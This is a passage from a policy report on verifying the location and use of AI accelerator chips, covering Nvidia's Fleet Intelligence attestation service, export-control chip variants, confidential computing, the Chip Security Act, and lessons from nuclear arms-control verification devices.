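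That level of accuracy is enough for some questions but not others. A server in Singapore might check a chip that is supposed to be across the border in Malaysia. If the signed reply comes back after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,750 kilometres. The chip may still be in Malaysia on a slow connection, but the measurement no longer rules out Shenzhen.

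Nvidia presented the product mainly as a way to manage data centres. It described an opt-in service that reads data on temperature, power use and errors but cannot change anything on the chip, and stressed that its GPUs contain no kill switch. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that smugglers would not install it.

Nvidia made the service generally available on 11 May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia, 2026). It is free, and the program that runs on the customer's servers is open source. As in the setup that Intel documents, a service run by Nvidia checks the GPU's signed evidence. It compares the chip's firmware and configuration with reference values that Nvidia produces with each new firmware build, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs the check every day or whenever the customer asks. Its launch post covers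 all this in detail but omits the delay measurement, so outsiders cannot use the post to judge how reliable the location is.

The vendor can also keep improving software after release. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, version 1.4 added support for older accelerators such as the A100, which the tool had previously rejected, and version 1.5 added inventory reports with Nvidia's digital signature. An earlier update corrected an error that gave several GB200 chips the same serial number. This error is a nuisance in a tool for monitoring temperatures, but it could have misled an inspecting party that counts chips by serial number. If the fault had been in the silicon, Nvidia would have needed a new chip or a workaround.

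Nvidia still had to get customers to participate, and it began to do so through its commercial power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. They are to use it to show the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, which chips they have and where.

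The requirement therefore came about 19 months after the first report of the planned bill and less than a year after the first report of the software. This is much faster than any of the nuclear information barriers moved from a prototype towards use. The speed also supports what Bill Foster, the congressman behind the bill, told MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), Foster told the magazine that Nvidia's engineers privately agreed they could build the tracking he wanted, while their trade association publicly called it "potentially infeasible". He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

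The speed is weaker evidence of how quickly new hardware could be developed. Nvidia had announced Blackwell more than a year before the first reports of the bill, so the keys and signing circuits were already in the chips. Without them, Fleet Intelligence could still have collected temperatures and serial numbers, but it would have had to rely on the server to identify the chip correctly.

### What Fleet Intelligence leaves unproven

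Nvidia counts more than 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence but has not said how many of them can attest. At general release, the tool supported Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and Rubin, but it offered attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper has the basic attestation function, since Intel lists the H100 among the chips that its own service can attest. For a Hopper chip in Fleet Intelligence, however, the inspecting party gets ordinary data from the operator's server and no signed proof of identity. The Fleet Intelligence total is also modest compared with the "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs that Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud service.

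A passing check confirms that a genuine chip with approved firmware answered. This would help against a trick that American prosecutors described in a case involving Super Micro servers. According to Tom's Hardware, the accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy server shells and shipped the real machines onward. Empty shells would fail the check because they can't sign a challenge. But the check covers only enrolled chips, and a smuggler can take an unenrolled chip or disconnect an enrolled one. A chip that stops reporting may have been smuggled to China, sent for repair or cut off by a network fault. Since version 1.7, operators can set the tool to drop machines from its active list after a certain time offline. The tool keeps a record of the removals, so an auditor would have to request both that record and the current inventory.

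A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or for what. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a foreign company can rent computing power in another country without importing any components. Fleet Intelligence records how busy a chip is, but a high reading could come from either a forbidden training run or a permitted one.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows how strictly the new rule will be enforced. TecnoAndroid notes that the company has not said when the rule starts or exactly how audits will check locations, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no stated penalty for customers who fail to comply. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Of the six stages, Fleet Intelligence has passed the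 prototype and is close to first operational use. It will reach that stage when an export control officer relies on one of its reports to decide whether a customer has obeyed the law.

### Export versions of existing chips

Nvidia's products for China show how quickly a vendor can change a chip without designing a new one. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 in China. General rules followed on 7 October, restricting chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips, because large AI models need many chips working together.

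By early November 2022 Nvidia was selling the A800, an A100 whose connection speed it had cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. By March 2023 it had introduced the H800, a similar version of the H100. On 17 October 2023 the US government changed the rules so that they no longer depended on connection speed, and both products fell under the restrictions. Within weeks there were reports of another version, the H20, which went on sale in 2024. The H20 had more memory than the H100, but its peak speed in a common 16-bit number format was 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100.

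Each of these versions took only months because Nvidia was reducing what an existing chip could do. A manufacturer can disable part of a finished chip by burning out tiny fuses on it, or it can set a limit in firmware. A burned fuse is much harder to reverse than a firmware limit. Nvidia said that customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the legal limit, but it did not publish details of how it enforced this.

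An earlier Nvidia product showed how a limit that depends on software can fail. In February 2021 the company released the RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, with a function that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved the card's speed. Nvidia said that users could not remove the limit because the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another. Within three weeks the company accidentally published a driver for developers that removed it.

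Governance features often require adding a function to a chip, which is harder than removing one. Firmware can add a function only where suitable circuits exist. Ansari cites the performance counters on the H100, which already record arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Engineers could adapt them to report how much computing a chip has done and, with additional logic, to enforce a maximum set by a licence. This would be the cheapest form of on-chip metering but also the weakest, since the counters are designed to help programmers find errors and are accessible through ordinary firmware interfaces. A cloud company could use them to comply with domestic law, but a state that wanted to hide a training run would probably start by falsifying the readings.

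### Confidential computing from Hopper to Rubin

Confidential computing required new hardware. Nvidia announced it on 22 March 2022 as a feature of the H100, the first chip of the Hopper generation, which went into full production that September. Selected customers could try confidential computing from July 2023, and Nvidia made it generally available in April 2024, 25 months after the announcement and about 19 months after full production began.

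Most of this delay came after the circuits existed. Nvidia still had to finish the driver, firmware and attestation service, and make them work with security functions in Intel and AMD processors. A protected GPU is of little use if the operator can read the same data in the main processor's memory. Customers can therefore use a chip's security functions only some time after it ships in volume, and a timetable for a governance feature that ends at shipment may be more than a year too short.

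The public record starts with the announcement, so it also leaves out the design work. If Hopper had a freeze about 15 months before full production, as in the hypothetical schedule, somebody at Nvidia must have asked for the function by mid-2021, and probably well before that. The first version would then have taken at least 34 months from request to general release.

In that version, data moving between the main processor and the H100 had to pass through an encrypted holding area in ordinary memory, which slowed some tasks. Traffic between H100s was not encrypted in the same way, which was a serious limitation for large models that run across many chips. With Blackwell, announced in March 2024, Nvidia added protection for the links between GPUs and promised nearly the same speed as without encryption. By June 2026, Intel's service listed attestation for the B200, the Blackwell successor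 to the H100, in both single-chip and multi-chip setups.

In January 2026 Nvidia presented the third version, which came with Rubin and extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, their main processors and their connections. Fleet Intelligence listed attestation for Rubin that May, so the gap between hardware and software was much shorter this time. After its first announcement, Nvidia needed nearly four years to get from a single protected chip to a protected rack, even though paying customers wanted the function.

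The circuits proposed for stronger governance features are at a much earlier stage. One design that Ansari describes, by the security researcher James Petrie, spreads small blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance of computing that shrinks with use, and it stops the chip's essential functions when the allowance runs out unless it receives a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Space is therefore not the main obstacle. However, the blocks have no common protective shell, so an attacker with the right equipment could reach each of them.

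A rival design puts the control in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and Ansari finds no published estimate of how much it would slow the chip. He suggests using the existing counters first, for cooperative companies, while engineers develop the enclosed processor for agreements that need more assurance. He found no working prototype of either new design in the literature he reviewed. Confidential computing took years even with a vendor and a market, so these designs are unlikely to be faster unless governments or customers create comparable demand.

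### Whether AI shortens the design cycle

Chip companies already use AI tools that could make these durations obsolete. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that one such tool had done most of the work of redrawing a library of basic circuits for a new manufacturing process in a few days on a couple of GPUs. He said the whole job had previously taken about ten people most of a year. By Nvidia's own account, then, the tool saved a lot of time on one task, but the company's later chips still took years to develop.

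More recent results also concern individual tasks. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in a coming Tensor Processing Unit. Google did not report that the chip would arrive sooner as a result. In mid-2025 researchers at Nvidia published 783 problems in chip design and testing, and no model they tested solved more than 34 per cent of the code-writing tasks at the first attempt. Language models have improved a great deal since, so that score is a poor guide to what they can do now. None of these results measures the time from a chip's specification to its shipment, which is what matters for a governance feature.

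Suppose a chip takes 30 months to develop, including six to make and package the first silicon. Even if AI tools halved the time for all the other work, the project would still take 18 months. Any serious fault in the first silicon would add another round of manufacturing, so the tools might save more time by catching errors before tape-out than by writing the code faster. If they also let engineers test a new function in weeks, the vendor could freeze the design closer to tape-out and accept later requests.

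## Who orders, pays for and can refuse the hardware

Faster design tools help only after somebody has decided that a governance feature is worth building. Governments made that decision for the nuclear verification devices. They commissioned them, paid the laboratories and would have been the only users. For an AI chip, the vendor decides, and it must commit engineers and chip area to adding the feature to a product that already sells without it.

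### One customer or many

Nuclear projects had a single customer and didn't have to promise a profit, so they were easy to start, but they were also easy to stop. A chip feature can survive a change of government if ordinary customers want it. Operators would still use Fleet Intelligence to spot overheating GPUs even if Congress never passed a law on chip smuggling. However, the vendor can withdraw a feature without anyone else's agreement. In October 2022, a few weeks after Ethereum stopped relying on mining, Nvidia released a driver that removed the mining limit from its graphics cards. An inspecting party that relied on a commercial feature would need a law or contract requiring the vendor to include it in each new generation of chips.

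### Research budgets and the cost of delay

Public spending on verification research is small compared with a chipmaker's research budget. In 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, awarded a group of universities led by Michigan $25 million over five years for research on nuclear verification. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme for AI hardware that would cost about $30 million. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or about $35 million a day, which is more than the proposed programme would cost in total.

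The money would fund a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, as Ansari describes. The goal is a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then turn into a product. If a vendor froze a chip design containing the processor on the day the programme ended, and needed 15 months from freeze to shipment, the first chips would ship four years and three months after the programme began. Further development or a missed freeze would delay them.

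Public funding for a prototype doesn't ensure that a vendor will put the feature in its product. If an accelerator brought in $100 billion in its first year on sale, a two-week delay to correct a fault in a governance feature would postpone nearly $4 billion of revenue, more than a hundred times the cost of the research programme. The vendor therefore has a good reason to keep an unproven circuit out of its main product, even if somebody else has paid for the design.

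### What customers want

Some customers want functions that would also help with verification. AI developers want to protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Data-centre companies want to prove that nobody has tampered with the work they run for others. Ammann and Dalrymple compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled and hesitated to buy. Even so, they think companies probably won't build this hardware on their own, and certainly not in time for the data centres of the next few years. No company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and much of the benefit would go to the public.

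Cloud customers buy confidential computing because they don't fully trust the company that operates the machines. An AI company or a state that runs its own models in its own data centre has no such reason to buy it. In that case, nobody involved in the purchase wants the chip to resist tampering by its owner, which is what an inspecting party needs most. Commercial demand may be enough to get the keys, encryption and signed reports built, but the tamper-proof enclosure will probably require a law or a government buyer.

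### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would create part of that demand by law. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. As introduced, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

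The bill has since become slower and less specific. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year, after a report at 210 days and draft rules at 270 days |
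| What satisfies it | Location verification | Several methods, including on-site audits, signed statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, and location checks by timed signal |
| Study of stronger functions | Within one year, covering checks on what chips compute and ways to alter smuggled chips | Within two years, with neither subject named |
| Requiring the stronger functions | The Secretary must do so within two years of the study if they are appropriate | The Secretary may do so within two years of the study |
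| Chips inside the United States | Not covered | Expressly excluded |

Industry got much of what it asked for. In July 2025, Transformer reported, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade bodies wrote to the House committee asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The June text begins with such a review and requires the Secretary to consult the companies. It also lets the Secretary waive requirements that burden American competitiveness, under certain conditions.

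Under one clause, nothing in the text directs the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. The clause doesn't ban such a requirement, but it steers the Secretary towards software, firmware and inspections. Vendors could then comply without waiting for a design freeze, though the law would create little demand for stronger circuits.

If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, the first requirement would be due by the end of 2027 and the study of stronger functions by the end of 2028. The Secretary could then wait until the end of 2030 to require those functions, or decide not to require them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to these deadlines and to the word "periodic" in the inspection provision, since a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal background, but the four-year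 wait follows from the Act's text.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. It puts the cost of new private-sector duties below $214 million a year. That figure covers only companies that need no export licence but would have to answer the Commerce Department's questions. It excludes the cost of meeting licence conditions, which budget rules don't count as a mandate, so it doesn't show that chip tracking would be cheap for Nvidia.

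### The defence bill and Huang's testimony

Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so legislators often try to attach other measures to it. Huizenga drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) to add the Act to the fiscal 2026 bill, but the attempt failed. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

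The chip measures then gained new momentum when the press reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised language from the Chip Security Act and three other bills, and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

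Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, said on 3 December that there was up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The Act was still pending the next day (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

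In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling but said that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

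Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to limit which chips could go to countries of concern and how many, IANS reported. The Standard called this new openness to limits a notable shift. But accepting limits on sales is different from accepting a legally required function in every exported chip.

Huang's account of Megaspeed also shows a limit of software location checks. A chip in a box has no power, so it can't respond to a check, and someone still has to open the box. Nvidia had tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, where computers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. The Korea Times quotes Huang as saying that after a while "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia then put Megaspeed on its no-sale list.

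### Nvidia's case and the Clipper chip

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's case against built-in controls in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give secret access to it. Reber argued that either would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that the owner couldn't remove because it was part of the silicon. He also argued that the damage could spread far beyond AI, because GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He rejected the comparison with phone features that let owners locate or wipe their devices remotely, because those features are optional software that the user controls.

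Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in, using a key split between two government agencies. Each call carried a data field that investigators used to find the right key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could forge this field because its 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values. Few people outside government bought the devices, and the project had ended by 1996. Reber concluded that government backdoors create central weaknesses and destroy users' confidence.

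The Clipper chip is a fair comparison for a kill switch but a poor one for location verification. Clipper gave the government access to the content of calls, whereas a chip's signed and timed reply shows only its rough location. The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users keep the encryption while escaping the surveillance, but it didn't let strangers listen to calls. An inspecting party has reason to worry about a similar flaw, since a weakness in a fixed circuit could make the check useless on every chip already sold.

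Supporters of the Act make a similar distinction. Transformer points out that neither timed location checks nor the bill requires a kill switch or a backdoor. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains that a timed reply can rule out distant locations but doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing. James Petrie, by then a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, answers the objection that chip changes take years by saying that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Nvidia has since shown with Fleet Intelligence that it can monitor chips without being able to control them.

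Nvidia had some grounds for its concern about kill switches. The 2025 bill would have required the Secretary to study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included disabling them. The June 2026 text includes no such study and specifies that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work. This answers much of the security objection, but both versions would let the government keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, and that record would be an obvious target for spies.

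Cost is a weaker objection, at least for location checks, because Nvidia now gives the software away. The fear of losing foreign customers is more serious. A cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf can't easily tell whether location checks will lead to further controls, which the next American government might demand. If enough customers left, the United States would lose both the sales and the information the checks provide.

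One stated aim of the 2025 bill is to allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries once chips carry security functions, and the June text lets the Secretary recommend looser export rules for such chips. Foreign customers may accept the security functions in exchange while American chips are scarce and much better than the alternatives. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese rival, was still far behind in quality and scale. As that gap narrows, customers will find it easier to refuse.

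### The Chinese regulator's questions

China had raised suspicions before Reber wrote his post. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, the chip Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one.

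Congress hadn't passed a tracking law by then, but the proposal alone had given the regulator an argument. China also had a commercial motive, because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. It is therefore hard to say how much a better-designed feature could reduce the distrust.

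Nvidia now has fewer sales to lose in China, so the threat of lost sales matters mainly in other countries. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, The Standard reports. According to Lau and colleagues, the US government had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped.

### From export control to mutual agreement

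An agreement between the United States and China would need the feature on chips in both countries. The Act's June text excludes chips inside the United States, and American rules keep the best chips out of China. If the Act worked as planned, coverage would grow mostly in third countries, and many of the chips installed in the United States and China would remain uncovered.

An export control officer wants to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, whereas under a mutual agreement both countries could legally own chips and each would want to know what the other was doing with them. The 2025 bill at least called for a study of workload verification, meaning checks on what a chip has computed, but the June text no longer mentions it.

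Fleet Intelligence's results go to Nvidia and an American agency. A Chinese inspecting party would therefore have to trust an American company's verdict, and a Chinese host would be sending data about its own data centres to its rival. In the Trilateral Initiative, by contrast, the two states and the IAEA agreed on what the device should measure and show.

An agreement could still reuse some of this work. Signing keys and timing servers can serve any inspecting party that both sides accept, so the circuits could stay the same while a different party runs the service. Rehman adds that a record of every exported chip's location and user could later help verify a treaty. The bill allows the Secretary to keep such a record but doesn't require it.

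None of this would cover accelerators designed in China. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips within a year. Suppose a Chinese host has 600,000 Nvidia chips and 400,000 from Huawei. If every Nvidia chip carries a working feature and no Huawei chip does, coverage is 60 per cent, and the host can run a forbidden training job on the Huawei chips. Export controls make this worse, because each Nvidia chip that Chinese companies replace with a domestic one lowers the share of chips that Nvidia alone can cover.

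Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese vendors would therefore have to take part, and they have their own design schedules. In September 2025 Huawei announced new Ascend accelerators for 2026, 2027 and 2028, so a request for a new feature could come too late for its design freezes as easily as for Nvidia's. The Chinese government could probably order a domestic vendor to add a feature more easily than Washington could order Nvidia to. But Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips, which is a strong reason to refuse any circuit that lowers output.

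American engineers can't freely give a finished design to Huawei or Cambricon, because both are on the US government's Entity List, which restricts transfers of American technology to them. Published technology is generally exempt, which strengthens Ammann and Dalrymple's case for open specifications that any company can implement. Vendors in each country could then build their own version, and the slower of them would determine when both countries had enough equipped chips for an agreement.

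## How rival states come to trust a device or a chip

An open specification would let vendors in two countries build the same governance feature, but neither government would know whether the other country's vendor had followed the specification or had secretly added something. Nuclear laboratories have long struggled with this problem, and Benz and Tolk (2018) wrote in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* that research on it had already been going on for 30 years.

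### Who handles the device last

The inspecting party authenticates a device, and the host certifies it. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* divides authentication into checking whether the builders assembled the device as designed, whether it works as designed, and whether it contains a hidden feature that would let false material pass. PNNL, an American government laboratory, notes that the IAEA calls this kind of check on equipment a "vulnerability assessment". Brotz finds in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that authentication and certification both test whether the device does everything the two sides agreed on and nothing else.

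The two sides therefore want much the same design. MacArthur and colleagues listed useful design principles for each job, and nearly all the principles appeared on both lists, including simplicity, separate modules and complete documentation. Both sides also want to ban "black boxes", meaning any part of the device that one side doesn't fully understand.

Once a device is built, the host and the inspecting party each want to be the last to examine it in private, and only one of them can be. If the inspecting party examines it alone after the host has checked it, an inspector could add a hidden transmitter, so the host has to check it again. During that second check, the host could add a switch that turns the light green, so the inspecting party can no longer be sure of the device either. Leaving the inspecting party's private check until after the inspection doesn't help, because by then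 the device has measured a secret object and the host will worry that some trace remains in its electronics. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea described this as an unresolved problem, since one party's authentication could make the equipment less credible to the others.

Most projects let one side check the device last. The IAEA designs, builds and authenticates its own instruments for ordinary inspections, then gives the host a chance to certify them. In the American demonstration of August 2000, the host built and certified the machine, and the other side would have had only a limited chance to authenticate it.

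MacArthur and colleagues write that the host needs total confidence, whereas the inspecting party needs only "appropriate" confidence. They expect reciprocity to limit the advantage this seems to give the host, since today's host will be the inspecting party on the next visit. Reciprocity is a weaker restraint when an international body inspects, because that body never acts as host. It is missing from American export controls, under which only one side's chips are checked.

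### Two options from the Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative's working group identified two possible solutions. In the first, the IAEA would produce the system and the two states would review it. Cliff and colleagues report that this review might take as long as 18 months. In the second, the states would produce several copies, and the IAEA would take one away to study and put the others under seal. The group considered the second option more workable.

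MacArthur and colleagues later developed the second option into a full procedure. The two sides design the device together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspecting party picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home, where its engineers can dismantle it. Both sides seal any remaining copies as spares. The two sides then test the chosen device together at the site and use it. The host never has to let the other side examine the working device in private, and it can't predict which copy the other side will dismantle.

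Under this procedure, the inspecting party has to guard the chosen device inside the host's facility until the inspection, which MacArthur and colleagues warn can become cumbersome and expensive. The final test is also difficult, because the test objects contain kilograms of the host's plutonium and it is hard to put one into the device without the host knowing which one it is. A dishonest host that knew could make the device behave correctly just for the test.

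In a newer approach, engineers feed the device many varied inputs and compare its responses with its earlier ones. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* describes how this method detected two types of tampering in a gamma-ray detector, even though random noise makes every reading slightly different.

An 18-month review is tolerable for a nuclear instrument that will stay in use for ten years, but an accelerator vendor may release a new generation every year. If the review started when a chip first shipped, it would end six months after the next generation shipped. If the vendor instead gave reviewers access to its design files when it froze the design, 15 months before shipping, the review would end only three months after the chip shipped. The reviewers would still have to confirm that the factory had built the chip to that design.

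### What a random sample can catch

Suppose the host has altered *k* of *n* copies, and the inspecting party draws *m* copies at random and dismantles them. The chance of catching at least one altered copy is

*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* objects from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all the dismantled copies are clean.

If the inspecting party dismantles three devices chosen at random from a batch of 10, its chance of finding an altered one is 30 per cent if the host altered one, 71 per cent if it altered three and 92 per cent if it altered five. One altered device is enough to falsify an inspection, but the inspecting party also chooses the device used in the inspection at random, so the host can't be sure that an altered one will be used. The host's best plan is to alter two, which gives it a 13 per cent chance that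 one is used and the other isn't found, against a 53 per cent chance that the inspecting party finds at least one.

The same formula gives these results for a shipment of 100,000 chips:

| Altered chips | Chance of catching one if 3 are dismantled | Chance if 300 are dismantled | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 95% | About 300 |
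| 5,000 | 14% | More than 99.9% | 59 |

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips because a state needs thousands for a large forbidden training run. If it has altered 5,000 chips in a shipment of 100,000, a random sample of 59 will probably include one. For stored plutonium, the Trilateral group informally treated a loss of about one per cent of the inventory as strategically important. To have the same chance of finding an altered chip when only one per cent are altered, inspectors would need to sample about 300. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, dismantling them would destroy $9 million worth of hardware from a $3 billion shipment.

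These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, it needs a sample about twice as large. The sample also has to come from the whole shipment, because chips the host has hidden can't be selected.

Sampling is of little use against a flaw that every copy shares. The formula gives certain detection in this case, because *k* equals *n*, but in practice the sampled chips all look alike, so nothing appears to have been altered, and dismantling 300 chips reveals no more than dismantling one. The inspecting party can find a shared flaw only if it knows independently what the circuit should look like, which it does after a joint design project but not when a vendor keeps the design closed.

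### Information barriers on old processors

Some researchers have tried to build information barriers simple enough for both sides to check completely. Kütt and Glaser (2019) point out in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that most earlier projects used fairly complex hardware or software, even though their developers praised simplicity. The Next Generation system, for instance, ran a version of Windows XP. The Norwegian-British project came closer to the goal, with a modern 8-bit microcontroller and open software.

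Kütt and Glaser built their prototype inspection device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and built a larger copy from individual transistors. The processor is so limited that hiding a cheating program on it would be very difficult. It is also implausible that a designer in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device nobody had yet thought of.

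The second argument applies only to chips that are old, and a company still makes the 6502. The inspecting party would therefore need to establish each chip's age or compare X-ray images of it with the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser proposed both checks as future work.

Their device compares the object under inspection with a template. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and calculates

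χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*,

where *Mᵢ* is the number measured in range *i* and *Tᵢ* is the number in the template. If the template has 400 counts in one range and the object produces 440, that range adds 4 to the total. The object fails if the total exceeds an agreed limit. Each measurement takes two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added, and the results for the two groups were clearly separate.

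The prototype shows that an old processor can do the calculation, but it hasn't measured plutonium, and the cards that connect the detector contain some newer parts. The template is also secret, so the host would need to store it safely. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes another attempt at simpler hardware, an information barrier that uses analog electronics. As of 2019, Kütt and Glaser knew of no information barrier that had satisfied both sides at once.

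### Why an accelerator is harder to trust

An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. Training a large AI model requires that complexity, so designers can't make the accelerator itself simple enough to check in the same way.

Baker and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Tighter security can slow a chip, so vendors have an incentive to compromise on it. Security experts they interviewed recommended reserving a separate region of the chip for security functions, but leading AI chips have no such region. The team also heard that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Researchers with physical access have already broken the attestation of current hardware.

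It is also less clear who supplied a chip. The Next Generation team bought commercial parts, but Brotz warns that equipment bought on the open market still counts as supplied by whoever last had sole control of it. By this rule, an accelerator that has spent a year in a Chinese data centre is the host's equipment, even if an American company designed it and a Taiwanese factory made it. An American inspecting party would have to consider what the host had done to the chip since delivery, and the Chinese host would have to worry about what the designer or the factory had built into it.

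Attestation requires a secret key, something nuclear engineers tried to avoid. In the slides for their talk, MacArthur and colleagues list "no secret keys" among the design rules for both sides. Anyone who accepts a chip's signed report has to trust that the manufacturer kept no copy of the key and that the host can't extract it.

### Checking the layout

One proposed remedy is to scan a sample of finished chips and compare their layout with the vendor's design files. This could reveal a flaw that the factory added to every chip, which random sampling alone would miss. Baker and colleagues list matching scans to design files as an unsolved research problem.

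Brotz's method for checking simpler electronics helps explain why trust is hard to establish. Engineers check each stage of a design against the one before: the circuit diagram against the agreed requirements, the list of connections against the diagram, the layout against that list, and the finished board against the layout. If they have a trusted copy, they can make an exact comparison, which fails if even one bit of software differs. Without one, they have to work out what the design does and whether it does anything extra. Brotz expects these functional comparisons to leave some doubt, and many of the tools for them don't exist yet.

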